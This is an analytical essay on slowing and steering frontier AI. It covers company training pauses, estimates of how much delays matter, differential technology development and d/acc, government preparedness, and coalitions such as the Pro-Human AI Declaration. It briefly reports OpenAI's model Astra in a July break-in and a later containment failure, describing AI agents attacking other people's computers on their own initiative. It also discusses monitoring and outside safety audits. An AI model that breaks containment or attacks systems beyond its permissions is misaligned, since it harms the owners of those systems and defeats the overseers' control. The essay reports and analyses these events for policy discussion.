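| OpenAI, from August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Work with less capable models | A confirmed repair and further simulated attacks |
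| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for the next model | Other research, and products | Better security and alignment |

In every case, the company that paused also decides when to resume. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Their findings do not show that resuming was unsafe, but the public learned of them three weeks after training had resumed, too late to object.

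Accidents prompted OpenAI's halts at least as much as thresholds did. The company suspended some work right after the July break-in, before it suspected that Astra was in the Critical class, and the September pause followed a containment failure. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper conceded that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as the ones used in aviation or nuclear power.

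### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Anthropic's delay has drawn scepticism. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That earlier disclosure makes the November announcement look like publicity, but the delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties.

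Delaying one training run by six weeks seems to postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by only a few days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because only that run is delayed, while the company's researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have.

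Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this commitment while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is usually not much less capable.

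These estimates depend on a model of how AI research will speed up, and Lifland describes some of them as highly uncertain. They also measure only delay, while Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. A halt that prevents the theft of a model could be worthwhile even if it delayed nothing. The value of waiting depends on what people do with the time, as in the theory of delay.

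A more basic objection is that the method works only if people can see the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei proposes driving a little more slowly, but Häggström thinks the driver should stop. If nobody can tell which model will be the first that people cannot control, a rule that halts only models known to be too dangerous may take effect one model too late. Amodei answers that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

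Lifland favours pausing AI research and development to seek an international deal. If governments slow it instead, he would rather they cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. A cap is cruder but requires less judgment about whether a particular model is safe. Lifland still thinks governments should have the power to block particular models, but he expects those decisions to remain contested, given the state of the science. The influenza dispute gives this expectation some support, because two groups of competent scientists differed by more than a factor of a million on the risk of a single kind of experiment.

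### Halts that others can check

A developer that halts voluntarily risks falling behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause when it proposed common limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems, starting with proof that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a model would attack a computer network. At most, developers could use it to decide when to look more closely.

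Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. OpenAI has given four outside organisations, including METR, access to unreleased models, training data and its own researchers, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that let the assessors investigate and report, but not stop a run or keep one stopped.

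Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file in advance what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The companies would still choose their triggers, at least at first, and they would resist giving up their freedom to improvise. But rivals would know beforehand what each had promised, and a company that resumed work early would lose any bond it had posted.

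## Building protective technology first

A halt can give people time to build protection. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces this aim to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and helped threatened cities defend themselves. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical.

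### The order of inventions

Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he started from the weakness of bans. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covers a machine that copies itself and destroys the natural world. Like Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, Bostrom doubted that a ban on such a machine could prevent every violation. But people could still influence how soon each technology arrived, and so perhaps the order in which they arrived.

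A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a new weapon will be widely available in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those five years is about 18%. Finishing the defence three years sooner cuts it to about 8%, and so does delaying the weapon by three years. If both arrive three years sooner, the risk is still about 18%.

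Sandberg gives the historical example of ocean travel and vaccines. Nothing required people to start crossing oceans first, and developing vaccines first could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. This assumes that the sailors would have brought the vaccines and shared them.

Bostrom's version allowed for coercion. He considered a case in which hate groups would soon be able to build destructive nanomachines and nobody had a defence. He argued that responsible countries should then restrict the technology until a defence was ready, and use force as a last resort against a country that refused to join them.

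### Sorting the work on pathogens

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a method for funders and regulators. The method is modelled on climate policy, which has promoted low-emission technologies as well as restricting pollution. It sorts technologies into four categories by their effect on a particular risk. The examples in this table illustrate how the sorting might work.

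| Category | Effect | In pathogen research | In energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Making a virus spread more easily | Coal power |
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | Using a strain that cannot grow in human cells | Carbon capture |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | Vaccines and virus detection | Flood barriers |
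| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Studying only parts of a virus | Solar power |

Detection is the clearest example of a protective technology. A system that finds new viruses in sewage helps against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and is of little use to an attacker. Vaccines are a slightly less clear example, because a government planning a biological attack would want to protect its own soldiers first.

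Pathogen enhancement is the hardest to classify as protective or not, because its supporters see it as a step towards better vaccines. The answer depends on whether a safer method would lead to the same vaccines about as soon. If surveillance is too patchy to use the results, as critics of the bird flu experiments said, a funder should pay for surveillance first and reconsider the experiments once health officials could act on the results. This order avoids part of the dispute, because supporters and critics could both back the surveillance without agreeing on the odds of a laboratory accident.

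The method works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. They offer the method as one way to generate policy options, which governments would then have to judge on wider grounds. In 2024 they published a revised version as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

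Foresight is probably the harder condition to meet. Sandberg points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can influence a technology most when few of those it will affect have heard of it.

### Something to build

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme for people who like building things. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) appeared a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delay does great harm, but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He called his position "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

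Buterin wants people to build technology that makes defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful protector. Switzerland, for example, can leave many decisions to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

He applies these criteria to four kinds of defence:

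- Physical defence includes local supplies of food and energy that would survive a war.
- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, rapid tests and vaccines that many countries can make.
- Cyber defence protects computers in cases where everyone can agree who the attacker is.
- Information defence deals with lies and scams, where people may disagree about who is deceiving whom.

A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained what goes wrong without each part of the programme. Acceleration without a preference for defence leaves attack easy, so people constantly risk a catastrophe or a "protector" who takes permanent control. Centrally run defence fails if the centre is the source of danger. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly keeps developing the technology gets ahead.

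Building protective technology first appeals to both camps. Buterin observed that the AI safety movement seemed mainly to tell developers to stop, while accelerationists told them they were already heroes. He wanted to give developers useful and profitable work, which would also give the cautious protection that did not depend on everyone else's restraint. He also took seriously many enthusiasts' fear that safety rules would create a worldwide tyranny.

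According to Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Buterin's essay may be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular account warning of human extinction from AI have shared approvingly. But sharing an essay takes little commitment. It would be stronger evidence of agreement if the two camps funded the same projects or accepted the same delay to a dangerous one.

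### Who pays for protection

Clean air and secure software protect many people who never pay for them, so companies tend to invest too little in both. Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, treats this as the central problem and asks how a liberal society could align its markets and other institutions with differential development.

Some of the early money came from a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. According to Buterin, CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid emergency and then built up medical research in India. Balvi supports riskier projects against airborne disease, such as ultraviolet light that disinfects air, cheap tests, and software that searches public data for signs of epidemics. It requires its grantees to publish their designs for anyone to use.

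Buterin's essay inspired Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, to launch a programme for founders working on defensive technology. It covered their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money from other investors. This commercial approach can work for products that customers will buy, such as security software, but is less suited to a vaccine whose recipe is free.

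Buterin's 2025 review reports progress on open-source vaccines, more interest in indoor air quality, and a first conference day for people from all these fields. These are signs of activity, but they do not show how much safer people are, which would be hard to measure because pandemics are so rare.

Buterin also proposed two ways of raising more money. One, called deep funding, is for widely used projects that nobody wants to pay for. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other cases. The other is to make the owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Owners would then have a reason to buy protection, though small organisations might struggle to afford it.

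### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can build protection too, in the form of staff, information and legal powers. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock recommend this in *Radical Optionality*, an essay of April 2026. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. Their case rests on four premises:

- Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
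- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A dual-use technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

A government can accept all of Winter and Bullock's proposals without deciding whether AI will be mostly good or mostly bad. The two want governments to require safety reports from the leading developers, and eventually independent audits. They want employees to be able to report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if no law has been broken. They also want governments to test advanced models themselves, share the results with allies, set security standards that make models harder to steal, and hire more experts than they currently need. In the United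 States, their plan would have Congress give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a legal basis and more money. Britain already gives its equivalent about ten times as much funding.

They also want rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for one of the best models of the time. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

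Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could still be worth its cost. They are much more careful with developers' time than with taxpayers' money, which should make their plan acceptable to many benefit-focused actors. But they somewhat understate the burden when they call it negligible. They describe one abandoned reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months, but a useful email would have to contain the results of expensive tests.

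Both camps have reason to hesitate. Enthusiasts may fear that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock would have elected politicians supervise the officials, and they left wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them. Leaving them out makes the plan less useful to people who expect a sudden disaster, since a well-informed agency may still lack the authority to stop one. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support preparation in the meantime. That is good advice as long as the preparation does not become a reason to put off the rules.

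### One flaw, two uses

Software security is a hard test for all these ideas. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are security holes unknown to the software's makers. The same list of flaws can help the makers repair their software or help criminals attack it.

Sorting such a model by category does not help much, because the same skill serves both attack and defence. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that an advance that helps both equally is "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country makes it first. Buterin admits that some technologies fit both categories, but argues that ideas such as freedom have the same problem and people still find them useful.

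A better response is to control who gets access first. If the people who maintain important software can use the model before the public can, they have time to repair the flaws it finds. Winter and Bullock note that a developer can delay a release for this purpose only if nobody has stolen the model. They add that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. The defenders' advantage therefore depended on the company choosing to delay the release and keeping the model secure.

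Some tools also favour defence by their nature. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its designers specified, and sandboxing confines a program so that a fault in it does less damage. Both make whole classes of attack harder. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. Such technologies would solve the dual-use problem, but a program that searches for flaws has no easy way to detect whether its user intends to repair them.

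### When protection comes too late

After a software flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, including old equipment in hospitals and factories that may no longer receive updates. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. AI can speed up the writing and testing, but it may do much less to help a hospital install the fix on equipment it cannot switch off.

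Buterin found a broader version of this objection the most convincing criticism of his essay. If AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years later, there may be no time to secure the world's computers and clean its air. His favourite examples of success do not resolve this problem, because governments repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city smog after years of visible damage, and nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

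He replied that he would start with liability. If something stronger were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

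This largely concedes the point, because a plan for building protection also needs a way to pause AI. The pause mechanism is also hard to reconcile with decentralization, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. Buterin regards the pause as temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so people would have to use the pause to finish the defences.

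### Defence as an excuse

Almost any developer can describe its work as defensive. For example, an AI company can say it must build the best hacking model so that defenders have it before criminals do. This may be true, but the company would probably want to build the model anyway. Buterin noticed that some people who had adopted his label described their focus as "OFFENSE", and he thought many enthusiasts for decentralized AI paid too little attention to defence.

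Differential development involves both building protective technology and slowing dangerous technology, and it is tempting to use the first as an excuse to skip the second because it is more popular. Building protection creates jobs and products, while slowing a dangerous technology takes something away from people who will resist. Sandberg openly prefers to focus on speeding up helpful technologies, partly because bans so often fail. If everyone makes the same choice, the risk-focused camp loses the delay it was counting on, and the compromise between the camps amounts to ordinary acceleration with more spending on safety.

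There is a serious argument for general acceleration. In the invented example, doubling the speed of all progress would halve the dangerous gap to two and a half years and cut the risk from 18% to about 10%. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 when he listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He thought it could shorten the period between dangerous nanomachines and the defences against them, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway. The benefit in the example depends on the yearly risk staying at 4%, and it disappears if faster progress also gives attackers twice as many chances each year.

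A funder can ask a developer which gap its project would shorten and how it would act differently from a company that only wanted to be first. For a model that finds software flaws, good answers would include giving maintainers early access, paying for repairs as well as discoveries, and delaying public release until the most important repairs are in place. A developer that refuses any delay wants the benefits of being called defensive without giving the cautious camp anything in return.

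## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same rule for different reasons. Some want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because ecosystems depend on those species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without settling who is right. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an incompletely theorized agreement and argued that courts depend on it. Judges disagree deeply about justice but have many cases to decide and little time, so they agree on who wins and on a modest reason for it, and leave the larger questions open.

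Sunstein also uses the term for the reverse case, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what follows from it. Most Americans favour racial equality, for example, but divide over affirmative action. Legislators often create agencies this way, agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the agreement then have to decide what the words mean. The Atomic Energy Commission's standard of "reasonable assurance" had this weakness at Lagoona Beach.

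Sunstein (1995) is more interested in agreements about particular results. He observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people in a legal dispute get stuck on an abstraction, they become more specific. People who write political declarations tend instead to look for words general enough for everyone to sign.

### The distraction argument

In AI, two communities that both want stricter rules are the obvious candidates for such an agreement. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might deceive people or escape their control. AI ethics researchers study harms AI already causes, such as biased risk scores in criminal courts, invasive surveillance and miserable conditions for the workers who label data.

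They have quarrelled in public for about ten years. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a typical attack from 2016, in which Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called the fear of superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The full argument, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) give it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe is lost to people whom AI is harming now. Those people, many of them from marginalised groups, then have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a hypothetical danger.

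Some critics go further and accuse AI companies of encouraging talk of extinction to avoid scrutiny of their current products. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) reports this suspicion, and also reports that many safety advocates treat present harms as trivial.

One reply to the distraction argument is that the future matters more, as in Bostrom's case for caution. Baum finds it ironic that the principle behind this view, that all lives count equally, leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it. The reply about the future is a weak answer to Crawford because it accepts that attention will move away from present victims and only defends the move.

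Baum's other, better reply is to doubt that the two causes have to compete. Engineers who start to care about biased software may later care about more distant effects, and governments that hire AI experts to deal with today's problems will also be better prepared for later ones. Whether the causes compete depends on the resource. A foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, so they do compete for grants, but a law that requires outside audits can cover both bias and dangerous capabilities.

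Safety researchers, for their part, object that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be morally sound without specifying what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Political differences add to the mistrust. Arnold and Toner note that the ethics community's concerns resemble those of the contemporary left, while many safety advocates are closer to technology libertarians or national security hawks.

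### Redrawing the factions

Baum called the existing factions "presentists" and "futurists". To end their quarrel, he proposed replacing this division with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Crawford and Bostrom would then be allies. To illustrate this, Baum rewrote Crawford's passage so that the distraction was the scientists' pride in their achievement, and added existential threats to the list of neglected problems.

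The proposal made sense in 2018, when many AI researchers thought social consequences were not their responsibility. It does little to resolve the dispute between benefit-focused and risk-focused actors, because people on both sides are societalists. An investor who wants AI to cure cancer quickly and a campaigner who wants to halt AI both care about its effects on society.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. When researchers call an issue "near-term" or "long-term", they may be answering any of four questions:

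- How advanced are the AI systems involved?
- How far into the future do the effects reach?
- How certain and well understood are those effects?
- How extreme could they be?

Present technology can cause long-term problems. Ordinary software that decides who gets a loan, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such problems because they belong to neither camp. OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 is also hard to place, because its victims were real companies, but AI agents that attack other people's computers on their own initiative used to be a standard example of a distant worry.

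The labels also make people argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once tried to refute Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two disagreed instead about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem in advance. Clearing up such confusions helps, but some people would still prefer to work on well-understood harms, while others would give priority to extreme ones.

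### One measure, two sets of reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who both work on AI policy, applied Sunstein's idea to these communities. They proposed setting a disagreement aside only when it is hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and both sides urgently want to address the same practical problem. They admitted that someone might deny the urgency, though that is harder to do now than it was in 2021.

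Stix and Maas suggested several policies that both communities could support, and Arnold and Toner later added more. The reasons differ from one community to the other:

| Measure | A reason from AI ethics | A reason from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in publishing research that others could misuse | Criminals could use it against vulnerable people | The same openness could later spread much more dangerous systems |
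| Limits on AI that watches or manipulates people | Companies profit by steering people's behaviour | One group could use such tools to impose its values permanently |
| A public system for reporting AI incidents | Officials could act on harms already occurring | Failures in today's models may show how stronger ones will fail |

Stix and Maas also list rules for military AI, and people from both communities had already campaigned together for such rules. Arnold and Toner add outside audits, better methods of measuring what AI systems can do, legal liability, and more expertise in government. As a first step on audits, they suggest that American agencies buy certain AI systems only if an independent auditor has certified them. Winter and Bullock also recommend audits and expert hiring, without assuming that AI will turn out badly, so these measures could attract benefit-focused actors.

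Stix and Maas acknowledge that partners who never discuss why they agree do not know where their agreement ends, so a change in the technology may split them without warning. An early pact can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and makes the real differences harder to raise.

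Their historical evidence is thin. They credit a united group of scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, cite Asilomar as another success, and blame the feud between Drexler and Smalley for a missed opportunity in nanotechnology. Three hand-picked cases cannot show that unity made the difference. Asilomar is also a poor example of cooperation between rivals, since most of the participants wanted to do the same experiments.

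### How little the two fields talk

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and the rest from an existing collection of AI safety research and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers.

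Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
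| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available, 95.4% were disengaged. Outright attacks were even rarer than attempts at bridging, and ethics researchers wrote most of the attacks.

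Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone writing about how image software copes with noisy data has little reason to mention racial justice or human extinction, yet the paper still counts as disengaged. The researchers also did not check how often other neighbouring fields discuss each other, so it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

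OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, an AI model, assigned the scores. To check them, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random papers that it had labeled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, the researchers then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then their judgment was no longer independent of the model's.

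The figure of 59 is therefore approximate. Errors among the disengaged papers could change it a lot because there are so many of them. Even if the model had made no mistakes in the sample of 100, it could plausibly have misjudged up to 3% of the whole group, or about 100 papers, some of which might be bridging papers. Even with that many errors, more than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged.

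Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then labelled what the 163 papers in the rare modes said about particular risks and remedies. The paper endorsed the risk as serious or the remedy as useful in 71% of cases, did so with conditions in 26%, and objected in only 1.4%. Nobody compared these labels with an independent human reading, and researchers write more about remedies they like. If the labels are roughly right, though, most of the conflict is about priorities and framing, which is the situation Sunstein's method is meant for. About three-quarters of these papers in each field asked what tests of AI systems can prove, so better testing would be a natural joint project.

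Some safeguards conflict, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups. Two communities that agree on "safer models" may not discover such a conflict until an engineer has to choose a setting.

Roytburg and Miller had found a similar gap in December 2025 by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In this sample, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. When they removed the 300 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.5%.

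The separation may be less complete than these figures suggest. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. People also tend to write papers with colleagues from their own laboratory, but they can still support the same law as someone they have never met. A political pact requires far fewer contacts than joint research does, and a few well-placed people of the kind Sabatier called policy brokers may be enough, though the contact could end when they move on.

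### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a well-known open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, tried to form a much broader alliance. It brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans for a conference so secret that they did not know who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, left-wing organisers and supporters of President Trump meeting in the same room.

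The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it. The people include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because in the spring the list included a sports photography website and a network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence, and several names appeared twice.

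The signatories' reasons differ widely, as Sunstein's account allows. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies fears a "transhumanist project" to replace the family. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, added its own statement on work as part of human dignity. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have long worried about losing control of advanced AI.

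The text contains 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34. Roughly a dozen describe something that a legislature could require or forbid, and most of those still leave important choices open:

| Principle | What a law could do | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | Ban the development of superintelligence | What counts as superintelligence, as scientific consensus or as "strong public buy-in" |
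| Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | Require tests of whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts | Who runs the tests, and which results block a release |
| Bot-or-Not Labeling | Require labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | What to do when a person and an AI wrote something together |
| Personal Liability | Punish executives for catastrophic harm or prohibited products aimed at children | How much harm is catastrophic, and what the executive must have known |
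| No AI Personhood | Deny AI systems legal personhood | How to tell whether a system has been designed to deserve it |

Most of the other clauses are too general to bind anyone. Under "Genuine Value Creation", for example, AI development should prioritize real problems, which every AI company would claim to do already. This is the empty agreement that Stix and Maas feared, though some clauses do have real content.

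Signing also commits people to very little. According to the printable version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said publicly that some of the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

In the spring, the organisations that had signed the declaration included none of the companies that build frontier models. The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two leading centres of AI ethics research, were also missing, as were the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They may have objected to the text or to the other signatories, or nobody may have asked them. Meredith Whittaker, who founded AI Now with Crawford, did sign as an individual. On this evidence, the declaration has done more to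 connect safety advocates with unions and religious conservatives than with the organised AI ethics community.

### When someone has to write the law

Opponents of a proposal need not agree on an alternative, which helps explain how the Senate could vote 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Writing a new law is harder because the allies have to settle questions they could avoid while opposing a proposal.

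A Florida bill would have stopped children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Spitfire News reports that Humans First, a group that signed the declaration, lobbied for the bill. Its opponents included people who dislike age checks and digital identity cards. Their objection is serious, because a company can't keep children out without checking everyone's age. The declaration supports child protection, privacy and individual liberty, so both sides could quote it. The bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house said he would not allow a vote.

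Humans First did not stay neutral for long. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall where an associate of Bannon's appeared alongside an organiser known from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, it became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement.

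Bannon and Kremer later joined more than 60 allies of President Trump who asked him in May to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that this contradicted the prevailing White House preference for light regulation. The request was more precise than most of the declaration, so at least some signatories were willing to move from principles to measures. But they acted as members of one party appealing to their own president, without the unions and progressives who had signed the declaration with them. Groups on the left could still make the same demand separately, and legislators would not need the two sides to campaign together.

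These few cases from the declaration's first months suggest that a coalition this broad is easier to hold together around a finished bill than around a general programme. Once a bill becomes law, its supporters can fall out without undoing it, because repeal would need a new majority.

### A pact without the industry

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published 23 AI principles from another meeting at Asilomar, and their supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. This time the institute kept industry leaders out. AIChief, retelling a report in The Verge, quotes the institute's Emilia Javorsky calling this "a very deliberate design choice", since corporate interests often dominate such discussions.

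Sunstein's method works by leaving out contested reasons, but the declaration opens with one. Its preamble blames companies for a "race to replace" human beings and treats that race as the common danger behind the signatories' separate concerns. This gave a trade unionist and an evangelical pastor a shared concern, but it made the text much harder for a benefit-focused reader to sign.

The declaration's preamble expresses hope that AI could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, spoke of "incredible opportunities" when he presented it. Dawn reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House have nevertheless dismissed the institute's work as doom-mongering that would help China. Many of them already regarded the critics as a single group. Arnold and Toner note that a manifesto popular among investors listed "existential risk"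 and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

The institute's polling makes the divide between the public and the industry look wider than it may be. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred a future with humans in charge, protection for children, strong privacy and accountable companies, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Large majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose the first option. But that option combined half a dozen popular ideas, and neither option mentioned what people might have to give up, such as an earlier cure for a disease. The results are good evidence that the principles are popular, but much weaker evidence of how voters would choose between safety and speed.

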